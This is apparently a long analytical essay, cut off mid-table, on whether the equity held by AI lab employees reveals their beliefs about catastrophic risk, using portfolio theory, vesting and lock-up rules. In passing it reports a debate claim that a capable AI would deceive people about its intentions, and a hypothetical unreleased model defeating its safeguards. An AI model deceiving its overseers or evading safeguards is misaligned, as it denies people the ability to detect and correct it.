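# Do AI Lab Employees' Equity Holdings Reveal What They Believe About Catastrophic Risk?

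## The inference from equity to belief, and what AI lab employees own

The labs that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay their staff partly in equity. That equity has become extremely valuable, and many of the people who hold it say that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Some observers have concluded that these people cannot mean what they say. That conclusion depends on the idea of a revealed belief, which is a belief inferred from what a person does with their own money, regardless of what they say.

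The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave up his equity when he left (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), kept his job but backed Coxon in a public post, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took the post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

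### Two arguments about the same stock

The argument from holdings is that employees' investments are better evidence of their beliefs than their public warnings. A researcher risks little by telling a journalist that AI may kill everyone, and may even earn some respect from colleagues who agree. Keeping millions of dollars in one company's shares is a financial risk, since the shares would presumably become worthless if the company's work ended in disaster. On this argument, a researcher who warns of catastrophe but keeps the shares expects things to turn out fine.

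Published writing often raises a related question about the work rather than the stock. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour notes that people naturally wonder why anyone would keep building something they give a 10% chance of causing extinction, and gives the labs' usual answer that less careful people would otherwise build it first. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who is himself convinced of the danger, criticises the inconsistency more strongly. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues that Anthropic does not behave sensibly by its leaders' own stated worldview, and asks whether it changes the moral equation "if you get paid billions of dollars along the way". But Soares is criticising conduct, and a person can act badly on a belief they really hold. Building AI and owning stock in it are also separate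 acts. Someone may build it to keep it out of worse hands and own the stock because it came with the job, so the argument from holdings needs the stock to count as evidence by itself.

The marketing argument treats the same stock as a motive. Staff who own shares gain when the company looks powerful, and a product that might end the world makes it look very powerful. The technology critic Paris Marx makes roughly this argument in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), which holds that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. A better version does not require anyone to be lying. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that the warnings can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not", because buyers will assume that a machine able to wipe out civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as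 answering email. Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he calls their warnings "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

Some people in finance agree about the effect. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that a grave threat makes spending on AI a necessity rather than a choice, because companies and governments must then buy AI to defend themselves. Singh said of the attention the warnings attracted, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." An IPO roadshow is the tour on which a company courts investors before its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The investor Paul Kedrosky was less sure, and told Peck that some investors feared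 the talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares.

The marketing argument doesn't explain the warnings very well if it means that people invented the fear to promote their stock. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and while he had no job in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, who were mostly academics and mostly had no lab stock to promote. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

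*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay published by Obsolete in December 2024, argues that if talk of extinction were profitable, the heads of the largest technology firms should have promoted it most. Most of them dismissed the idea, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped". The essay also notes that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had become more optimistic as their companies grew, which would be odd if pessimism were good for business. Later events have undercut that second point. By the autumn of 2026, with one stock market listing imminent and another in prospect, Amodei was writing about the need to slow the pace of development and Altman was publicly praising a proposal for industry-wide limits.

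Serazio's version still holds despite these objections, because a warning can raise a share price no matter who gives it or why. For the same reason, it cannot show that the speaker is insincere. It also weakens the argument from holdings, because if talk of danger does raise the price, an employee who sincerely fears AI has a good financial reason to keep the shares, at least for a while.

### How the labs pay their staff

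Employees at these companies receive a cash salary and equity in one of two main forms. An option is a right to buy a share later at an exercise price that the company fixes when it grants the option. The holder can gain the difference if the share is later worth more than the exercise price, and doesn't have to buy if it is worth less. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share, which the employee usually receives after staying in the job for a set time. Private companies often deliver the share only once they have also gone public or been sold.

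Equity vests when the employee can leave without losing it. Grants commonly vest gradually over about four years. Employees cannot sell equity before it vests, so an unvested RSU shows at most that its holder has not quit, and nothing about what they would like to do with it.

Even vested equity can be hard to turn into cash. Anyone can sell shares in a listed company within seconds at a public price, but a private company's shares trade on no exchange. The holder has to find a buyer willing to pay without seeing the accounts that a listed company must publish, and usually needs the company's permission to sell. The company may occasionally hold a tender offer, in which employees can sell a limited amount of stock at a fixed price. Anthropic's employees were in this position for most of the company's life. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that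 US companies must file before a first public sale, no public market for its main class of shares existed before the offering. The listing opened that market, but a lock-up prevented the immediate sale of most staff shares.

### What they own

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the employees' combined stake at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 people.

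EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reaches this figure by adding the 1.77 billion shares under option to the 1.03 billion RSUs in the final prospectus (the sales document for investors) and multiplying the sum by $83. The total doesn't subtract tax or the roughly $5.2 billion employees would have to pay to exercise the options, and it leaves out any shares that staff already own outright. More important for what one can infer from the figure, none of the RSUs had met their service condition on the day of the listing. They make up about $85 billion, so more than a third of the total was stock that nobody could yet have chosen to keep.

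The options had an average exercise price of $2.91, so at $83 the shares were worth more than 28 times what the average option-holder had to pay. Hardly any of these people decided to put $44 million into Anthropic. They accepted a grant when the shares were worth a few dollars, and the price then rose. Keeping a stake that grew this way may still be evidence of a person's beliefs, but it is weaker evidence than buying one.

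Equity is also spread very unevenly among employees. The prospectus gives only totals, so the figures for individuals are estimates. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million, while Fore cites a CNBC count of at least 400 above $100 million. If all 2,800 still work at Anthropic, the remaining 2,500 or so hold $10 million or less, under a quarter of the average. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported on 28 November that the company's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close to nearer $1 trillion. At exactly $1 trillion, the same options and RSUs would be worth about $155 billion before costs, or $29 million per employee.

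OpenAI was still only considering a listing in October 2026, so its employees held stock without a daily market price. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in equity. That figure gives some sense of an individual stake at the time, but it is not a guide to the average now, because it comes from one person and OpenAI was much smaller then.

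Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its staff receive Alphabet stock, which has traded publicly for two decades. A DeepMind researcher can therefore sell vested shares far more easily than someone at a private lab, so keeping them is more of a choice. But that choice is weaker evidence of what the researcher believes about AI, because Alphabet also earns a great deal from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. A researcher who expected advanced AI to end badly for investors might still consider Alphabet a good investment.

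### What insiders say about the danger

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But by Soares's account, when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". In an earlier interview with Axios, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

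That ambiguity is common in the debate, and it matters when valuing stock. Extinction would make both cash and shares useless. A survivable catastrophe would leave cash with some value but might make the company's shares worthless.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the fullest recent account of opinion inside the labs, drawing on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether, and several fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Two dozen anonymous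 sources are too few to establish what share of several thousand employees agrees with them. Their worry is also mainly about releasing and controlling particular models, and an employee could share it without expecting anything close to extinction.

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern. Legal caution may account for some of this. US law requires every company going public to list its risks, and investors can sue over serious omissions, so lawyers tend to include many risks that nobody expects to materialize. But other companies follow the same law, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted over 90 pages of risk factors, nearly 70,000 words against Meta's 15,600, and judged Anthropic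 the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. Legal caution explains the length of the list better than it explains the inclusion of human extinction. Even so, the wording is the company's, and it doesn't establish what a given engineer believes.

Surveys might show what lab employees believe, but the best-known results do not report their answers separately. Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* describes a 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities produce a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold well short of human extinction. That figure pools everyone who answered, as does the one Alexander takes from Grace and colleagues. Both figures show that serious worry is common among people who study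 AI, but not whether those with lab stock worry more or less than the rest.

### Danger, failure and price

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three beliefs: that AI is dangerous, that the company will fail, and that its shares are overpriced. A person can hold any one without the other two.

A person can fear AI and still expect AI companies to do well. In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Altman said publicly that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". He may have been joking, but the two beliefs are compatible. An employee may also think AI is harmless and expect their employer to fail. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, told Peck that he worries far less about the end of humanity than about an ordinary operational or security failure, like the faulty software update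 that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value. A lab could also lose its value to cheaper rivals.

Thinking the shares are overpriced is different from expecting the company to fail, since a company can prosper for decades and still be a bad buy at $1.5 trillion. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic must grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs called the listing a test of "investor gullibility". Neither objection concerns extinction. An employee who agreed with Tsoukalas would have good reason to sell, and an observer could easily mistake the sale for fear of AI.

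Of these beliefs, the one about price bears most directly on whether to sell. Expecting the company to fail is a reason to sell only if the employee thinks failure is more likely than the market does. Fear of AI affects the stock's value only through some further event, which could raise or lower it. In Singh's scenario, frightened governments and companies buy more AI, which is good for shareholders, while in Kedrosky's the White House takes part of the company, which is bad for them. An accident might also bring claims that, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover, and the shares could then become worthless while their owners were still alive. An employee who expects a ruinous accident next spring therefore has an obvious reason to sell now, while one who expects extinction after ten years of soaring profits does not, though both are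 afraid of AI.

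## When fear of catastrophe would change what a person holds

An employee who is free to sell a vested share can either keep it or sell it at today's price and put the money somewhere else. Fear of an AI catastrophe should influence that choice only if the catastrophe would affect the value of the share and the value of the money differently. A simple payoff model shows when that would happen.

### Extinction on its own

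Suppose an employee holds a share that sells for $100 today. If people are still alive in five years, the employee expects the share to be worth $150 and $100 invested elsewhere to be worth $130, so keeping the share is better. Now add a 20% chance that everyone dies within the five years, which would make both investments useless. The expected value of the share falls to $120 (80% of $150), and that of the alternative falls to $104 (80% of $130). Keeping the share is still better by the same proportion, and this remains true at a 90% chance of extinction, when the expected values are $15 and $13.

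Let p be the probability of extinction, P today's price, R the factor by which money invested elsewhere will grow, and S what the share will be worth on average if people survive. Keeping the share is worth (1 − p) × S, and selling it is worth (1 − p) × P × R. The factor (1 − p) cancels, so for any p below 1, the employee should sell if P × R exceeds S. Two colleagues who agree about S should make the same choice even if one puts p at 1% and the other at 90%.

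Risk aversion doesn't change this. A risk-averse person, who would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $200 or nothing, will want a safer mix of investments, but they will want the same mix at any p because no mix helps them if everyone dies.

Investors were making this argument about nuclear war well before anyone applied it to AI labs. In a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution, Peter Thiel wrote that people who invest for the apocalypse miss great opportunities if it doesn't come and have nothing if it does. Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at BCA Research, reasoned the same way in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. He put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10% but still advised clients to stay bullish on stocks. He explained in eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022) that nobody can hedge against the collapse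 of the whole financial system, so investors may as well prepare for the other 90%.

Berezin seems to have been really worried, because he had also just bought a couple of bottles of potassium iodide, which people take to protect the thyroid from radiation. That purchase was better evidence of what he thought about nuclear war than his view of stocks, which would have led people to the wrong conclusion.

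The economist Robert Merton had proved a more general version decades earlier. Merton (1971), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules*, considered an investor who might die at any moment, with a constant risk per year, and who cared nothing for leaving an inheritance. Such a person should behave as if they would live forever but were more impatient, discounting the future at a rate that reflects the risk of death. In the standard version of Merton's model, the fraction of wealth to keep in a stock is

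(expected return − safe interest rate) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of the return).

The formula doesn't include impatience, so it doesn't include the risk of death either. Harcourt, Ulm and Daglish found in *Optimal Investment-Consumption Strategies under Uncertain Lifetimes* that the allocation stays the same when the risk of death rises with age, as it does for real people. A post on the blog Model Thinking, excerpted in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), applied the result to AI. For an investor choosing between a safe bond, an AI stock and a non-AI stock, the post concluded that "high estimates of doom do not suppress stock holdings".

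The proof needs some assumptions. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* points out that Merton assumed returns in one period are independent of returns in the next, and that historical evidence weakly suggests they are not. If stocks tend to recover after bad years, someone who expects to be around for fewer years has a little less reason to own them. This correction is minor, and a bigger one concerns what people do with money while they are still alive.

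### Selling in order to spend

Thiel wrote that it is more useful "to act as though one will live forever". Merton's investor does that but is also more impatient, so p still affects the decision through that impatience. Money spent this year benefits its owner before any catastrophe, while a share kept for five years does so only if its owner is alive to use it.

Suppose an employee who believes in the 20% risk over five years values a dollar of spending equally now or later. Selling the share and spending the proceeds is worth $100. Keeping it is worth 0.8 × S, so S must be at least $125 for keeping to be as good. The share must therefore grow at least 25% over the five years, or about 4.6% a year, if people survive. The table gives the same calculation for other beliefs.

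| Chance of extinction | Period | Growth needed over the period | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 11% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 5 years | 25% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5 years | 100% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 5 years | 900% | 58.5% |

Evan Hubinger's public estimate, somewhat above 10% within a decade, is close to the top row. An employee who shares that estimate and expects the stock to return more than 1% or 2% a year has no reason to sell everything and spend the proceeds. Only someone close to the bottom row would need to expect extraordinary growth to justify holding.

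These figures probably overstate the case for selling, because a second million dollars of spending in a year is worth much less to most people than the first. The best objection to the cancelling argument is that someone who really feared death would at least sell *some* shares and enjoy the money. That is correct, but because extra spending is worth less and less, they would sell only a fairly small amount.

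In Merton's framework, an employee who gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of their spending will spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to their rate of impatience. If that rate is ordinarily 2% and they have $10 million in freely saleable stock, they spend $200,000 a year. A 20% risk of extinction over five years is about 4.5% a year, which raises their spending to roughly $650,000. Their spending more than triples, but they sell only an extra 4.5% of their stock. At a 50% risk over five years, they would spend about $1.6 million in the first year and keep 84% invested.

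Someone with a stronger preference for steady spending would react less to the risk. Raising the model's risk-aversion setting from 1, its value in this example, to 4 cuts the extra spending at the 20% risk from about $450,000 to about $110,000. The Model Thinking post also reports that mortality matters much less to spending when risk aversion is high.

An employee who fears catastrophe should usually sell a little more stock each year than one who doesn't, but still keep most of it. If an employee has been free to sell for years but has never sold a share or spent more than their salary, that is some evidence against a strong fear of imminent death. The evidence is weaker if they plan to give the stock away later. A small sale is little evidence either way, since people with no fear of AI also sell shares to buy houses.

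### Catastrophes that leave cash intact

The decision changes if the feared event destroys the shares but not the money from selling them. A government might permanently halt the company's work after an accident, or the victims might win damages far larger than the company could pay. Let q be the chance of such an outcome if people survive. Keeping the share is now worth (1 − p) × (1 − q) × S, while selling it is still worth (1 − p) × P × R. The chance of extinction cancels as before, but q still affects the decision.

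With q at 20%, and ignoring interest, the share must reach $125 in the futures where nothing goes wrong to match $100 in cash. The figure is the same as in the spending example because in both cases selling secures something the holder would otherwise lose one time in five. But here the employee doesn't have to spend the money quickly, so the reason to sell applies to the whole holding, not only to the part needed for next year's expenses.

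Risk aversion also matters much more in this case. Suppose the share has a 75% chance of doubling and a 25% chance of becoming worthless. On average $100 becomes $150, so someone who cares only about averages would keep everything in the stock. The employee who values each doubling of wealth equally should keep just half of their wealth in it, because losing everything would hurt them far more than doubling their wealth would help. If the chance of the share becoming worthless rises to 40%, $100 still becomes $120 on average, but that employee should keep only a fifth of their wealth in the stock.

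Merton's paper also contains this contrast. In another of his examples, a bond may default and become worthless while its owner lives on. Default and death both occur without warning and at a constant rate in these examples, but the risk of default increases the investor's demand for the *other* asset. So if the lab share is the asset that may collapse, the investor moves money out of it.

A little historical evidence suggests that investors make this distinction. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) mentions research on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when shares of companies headquartered in likely Soviet target cities did worse than others. A company's location matters to an investor only if some cities and some investors will survive. The paper warns that such studies have severe limitations, and this one covers a single crisis.

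Whether to sell depends on whether the cash would still be usable after the catastrophe, which may have little to do with how many people die. For a shareholder, a war that permanently closed the banks and exchanges would be financially close to extinction, even if most people survived. But an accident that killed nobody and led a court to bankrupt the company would be an excellent reason to have sold.

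### Outcomes that are good for AI shareholders

Some people expect AI to take over most paid work, with the gains going to whoever owns the AI, but don't fear extinction or the collapse of the labs. Most of the population would be much worse off in that scenario, but the labs' stock would be worth much more, so a person who expects it has a reason to buy.

Chen (2026) models such a case in *Hedging the Singularity*. (Chen, who is at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.) In the model, each year brings a small chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before. AI companies' dividends more than triple. At the model's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after that loss. Because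 AI stocks pay out more just when this happens, they work like insurance, and people will pay extra for them.

If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and can't cause extinction, AI stocks in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times. These figures come from illustrative settings and are not estimates of what real AI stocks are worth, but they show that fear of AI can be a reason to own AI stocks. A lab employee has some of the same motive as Chen's household, because the shares would help a researcher who lost their job to automation. They wouldn't provide that insurance if the lab itself failed, since the employee would lose both the salary and the value of the stock.

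Chen also adds extinction to the model. If a fifth of the leaps kill everyone, the ratio between the two valuations falls from 2.0 to 1.7. The cancelling argument doesn't apply here because extinction is no longer independent of the company's fortunes. It happens only in futures where AI has advanced enormously, which are also the ones where AI stocks would have paid best. Merton's theorem assumes that the date of death is unrelated to returns, which is reasonable for death from a heart attack but doubtful for death caused by AI.

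### Why worried staff may hold more

A belief in fast progress tends to raise both the danger a person sees and the profits they expect. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, divides the typical worried view into two claims: AI capabilities will accelerate enormously, and this might lead to human extinction. The first claim matters more to an investor, and optimists make it too. Yglesias notes that the financial advice he has received from people worried about AI was mostly bullish. He made money by following their advice to buy stock in the chipmaker Nvidia, and regrets not following the advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid in stock. He considers the opposite of the worried view, for an investor, to be that AI is a bubble.

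The effect can be large enough to reverse the usual inference. In a simple example where cash earns nothing, two employees both think the share, now worth $100, will be worth $300 in ten years if AI transforms the economy and everyone survives, and $50 if AI disappoints.

- Ana puts the chance of transformation at 60%, and thinks that if it happens there is a 30% chance it kills everyone. Her overall probability of extinction is 18%.
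- Ben puts the chance of transformation at 20%, with a 10% chance of extinction if it happens. His overall probability is 2%.

Assuming people survive, Ana puts the chance of transformation at about 51% and the share's expected value at $178, while Ben puts them at about 18% and $96. Ana should therefore keep her shares and Ben should sell his, although she is nine times as worried as he is. An observer who took holding as a sign of calm would wrongly conclude that Ben is the more worried of the two.

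However, if Ana came to think that transformative AI would almost certainly kill everyone, then in most of the futures where she was alive to own the stock, AI would have disappointed and the share would be worth $50. With these numbers, she should sell once she puts the chance of death, given transformation, above about 83%. So p cancels only when S is averaged over the futures in which people survive. That average may be low for the most pessimistic employees, in which case their holdings are slightly better evidence than the holdings of people with more moderate fears.

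Tom Chivers made the moderate case in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). His median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, so betting against the market would be a terrible idea. He also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

### What the price already contains

Fear of a ruinous lawsuit can be a reason to sell, but only if the employee thinks ruin is more likely than other investors do. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if the company avoids ruin and nothing if it doesn't, and that investors on average put the chance of ruin at 25%. Ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk, the share trades at $150. An employee who thinks the chance is 40% values it at $120 and should sell. But if other investors put the chance at 50%, the share trades at only $100, and the same employee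 should keep it. A trade therefore shows whether a person values the share above or below its market price, but not how likely they think a disaster is.

In his reply to Berezin, the economist Willem Buiter (2022) agreed that nobody can hedge the apocalypse, but denied that investors should therefore ignore it. In the full text, published in the Daily Maverick, he argues that a stock's fair value depends on all the dividends it is expected to pay, and a war that ended civilisation would end the dividends. If investors have underestimated that risk, stocks are overpriced, in what Buiter calls an "apocalypse-denial bubble". The bubble could burst without a war if investors recognised the risk, and anyone who had bet against stocks would then make a profit they could use.

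An employee who fears extinction in ten years but expects other investors to become afraid in two should sell before they do. The simple model omits this reason to sell. Extinction cancels out of the choice between holding and selling only if the employee would hold to the end rather than for two years. But the employee has to predict investors' reaction as well as the danger, and fear of AI might raise the price, as in Mandeep Singh's scenario.

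Share prices are also a poor guide to what investors collectively believe about extinction. In an appendix to their essay, Chow and colleagues argue that trying to forecast AI from share prices is futile. Their main reason is the cancelling argument, that AI companies can earn high profits only if the technology stays under human control, and that otherwise their stock goes to zero "along with everything else". They add that a government might seize a lab that succeeded, and that rapid growth would push up interest rates, which lowers the present value of future profits. If a company's expected profits doubled but the rate used to discount them rose from 5% to 12%, its shares would fall by about a sixth. One reader objected that relative prices are more informative than this, noting that Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year. The objection is fair as far as investors' expectations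 of progress go, but the rise doesn't show whether they thought progress was safe.

### Bets on the end of the world

If ordinary shareholding doesn't reveal what worried people believe, perhaps they should make bets that do. A simple bet on extinction doesn't work, because the winner can't collect. The usual solution is for a sceptic to pay the worried person first, say $100 now, and for the worried person to repay a larger sum in five years if the world is still there. Someone who puts the chance of extinction over that period at 20% would break even by repaying $125.

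This bet is the same bargain as selling a share and spending the money, and it has the same weakness. The worried person gains only by spending the $100 before the catastrophe, but the sceptic needs to trust that the worried person will still be able to repay. Setting the money aside to guarantee repayment would remove the gain. So people will probably bet less this way than their beliefs alone would suggest.

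Tyler Cowen, the economist who quotes Chivers, thinks these difficulties are an excuse. He proposes owning stocks as usual and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far below the current market price. A put is a right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays out when the market falls below that price. Puts far below the market are cheap because they usually expire worthless. Cowen argues that most bad AI scenarios pass through a stage of great alarm, when the puts would pay off, well before everyone died. He suspects that worried people don't buy them because they don't really think it will be that bad.

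The argument is a good one against anyone who expects visible, survivable disasters before an unsurvivable one, because the survivable ones are worth hedging. A lab employee could hedge even more simply by selling some of their own stock instead of buying puts. But puts would be wasted money for someone who expects a long boom and then a sudden end. At $10,000 a year, they would cost that person $100,000 over a decade and never pay out.

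In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen describes hearing this reply at a debate in Berkeley, where many of the worried participants insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise because a very capable AI would deceive people about its intentions. He found this suspicious. The position is at least coherent, but not everyone who fears AI can use it. An employee who publicly predicts a series of worsening accidents and thinks investors have overlooked them can't also say there will be nothing to trade on.

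Cowen also tells worried people not to bother listing the stocks they own, because a person can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. Only bets against the market, he says, "reveal your true soul". But if owning a stock is such weak evidence that someone believes in fast AI progress, an employee's equity can hardly be strong evidence that they don't believe in the danger.

### How far holding should move an observer

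The likelihood ratio measures how strongly holding stock indicates whether an employee is worried about catastrophe. It is the probability that an employee would hold the stock if they were worried, divided by the probability that they would hold it if they were not. A ratio of one means that holding the stock provides no evidence either way. The further the ratio is from one, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

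Suppose that 70% of worried employees and 75% of unworried ones hold their stock when free to sell. These numbers are invented, but a small gap is plausible if most worried people fear things that give them little reason to sell. Out of 1,000 employees, half of them worried, 350 worried and 375 unworried people would hold. An observer who learns that one of these employees held should lower their credence that she is worried from 50% to 350 out of 725, or about 48%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.93. Learning that she had sold would instead raise it to about 55%. Nobody can sell unvested stock, so the likelihood ratio for holding it is exactly one.

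Holding equity could even be evidence that an employee is worried. If worried employees resemble Ana more than Ben, perhaps 80% of them hold their equity, compared with 70% of unworried employees. The observer's credence that an employee who holds is worried should then rise to 53%.

The share of a whole workforce that holds its stock is weak evidence of how many employees are worried. On the original numbers, 40% of staff would be worried at a company where 73% held their stock, and 60% would be worried at a company where 72% held. A change in mortgage rates could easily shift the holding rate by one percentage point, so a difference that small wouldn't reliably show whether a minority or a majority was worried.

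Keeping stock is much better evidence about narrower beliefs, such as expecting that a court or a government will destroy the company within a year, that the market hasn't noticed, and that cash will keep its value. Perhaps 10% of employees who believe all three would keep stock they were free to sell, compared with 75% of other employees. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that an employee believed all three should lower that estimate to about 12% after seeing the employee keep the stock.

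## What AI lab employees were allowed to sell and what they sold

Keeping a share is evidence of its owner's beliefs only if the owner could have sold it, and OpenAI and Anthropic employees have rarely been free to sell much. By the first week of December 2026, an Anthropic employee who owned only vested shares could have sold at most a tenth of them since the company listed on 19 November, so keeping the other nine tenths was not evidence of her view of AI.

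### What can stop a sale

Employees can sell only vested equity, and none of Anthropic's outstanding RSUs had vested when the company listed. Companies also tend to require a minimum period of service or ownership to take part in a tender offer. OpenAI has limited its tenders to people who had held their stock for about two years. Anthropic required at least one year at the company for its 2026 tender, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

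These rules exclude more people than they seem to, because the labs have grown so fast. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, citing the company's filings, reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026. At least four in five employees at the time of the listing had therefore joined after 2024, and most of those were too new for the 2026 tender. The day of the listing was the earliest that most employees could have sold any equity.

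A tender usually also caps how much each person may sell. Suppose an employee has $100 million of vested stock, wants to sell all of it, and faces a cap of $30 million. She sells the maximum and still owns $70 million. Anyone who looks only at her remaining stock will count her as having chosen to hold.

Outside a tender, staff need the company's consent to sell, and Anthropic has warned that it would treat any transfer without consent as void, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a page for prospective sellers on Forge, a marketplace for private shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes a way around such rules, in which vehicles pool investors' money and sign side agreements with authorised shareholders. These agreements are hard for a company to police, and Axios thought Anthropic unlikely to enforce its warning much, since doing so could have delayed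 the listing. An employee desperate to sell might therefore have found a buyer, but she would have been breaking her employer's rules, and the buyer would presumably have wanted a large discount because he couldn't be sure of ever receiving the shares. The fact that an employee didn't sell this way is therefore very weak evidence that she wasn't worried about catastrophic risk.

An employee who can't sell might try to shed the risk by, for example, buying put options on the stock or borrowing against the shares. Companies commonly ban their staff from doing either, and lock-up agreements usually do too. US law also forbids directors and executives of listed companies to short their own company's stock, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. These bans don't normally stop anyone from buying puts on a broad stock market index, so they are only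 a partial answer to Tyler Cowen's complaint that worried people fail to hedge.

Insider-trading law also limits sales, and it restricts the best-informed employees most. US law forbids trading on important information that the public doesn't have. An employee may sell because of a general opinion that AI is dangerous, since that isn't inside information. But if a researcher learns that an unreleased model has defeated its safeguards and that the company will have to delay it by a year, selling because of that knowledge could be a crime, even though many people would want to sell. Employees with the most specific reasons for alarm may therefore be keeping their stock only to comply with the law.

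Listed companies reduce this legal risk by letting most employees trade only during windows of a few weeks after quarterly results. Reuters reported in July 2026, citing The Information, that Anthropic might go further and require all its employees to sell through preset trading plans, which usually only top executives and certain finance and legal staff have to use. Such a requirement would be unusual. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even directors and executives to trade solely this way, according to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Anthropic hoped to keep information flowing freely among its staff after the listing without exposing them to accusations, and to spread their sales over a longer period. It was then still discussing the proposal with advisers.

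A sale under a preset plan reflects what the employee believed when she adopted the plan, even if the shares are sold the morning after an AI accident. US rules require ordinary employees to wait at least 30 days between adopting a plan and making the first trade, and executives at least 90. An employee who becomes frightened in March may keep selling at the slow pace she chose in January.

After a listing, lock-ups temporarily stop employees from selling their shares, whatever their reasons for wanting to sell. The banks running the offering insist on lock-ups so that early shareholders don't sell too much stock at once. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most existing shareholders and up to 365 days for the co-founders and certain large holders, though the company releases some shares earlier.

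Tax delays sales more than it prevents them. The top US federal tax rate on the gain from selling a share is 20% if the seller has owned it for more than a year and 37% otherwise. An employee might have paid almost nothing, eleven months ago, for shares she could now sell for $100. Ignoring state taxes and a surcharge that applies either way, she would keep $63 if she sold today and $80 if she sold at the same price in a month or so. Waiting is better unless she expects the price to fall by more than about 21% in the meantime. RSUs give no such reason to wait, because the government taxes their full value as income when the shares arrive, whether or not the employee sells.

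### The sales on record

Staff at the two companies have had six main opportunities to sell since late 2024.

| Sale | Buyer | Company valuation | What staff could sell or did sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | Up to $1.5 billion in total |
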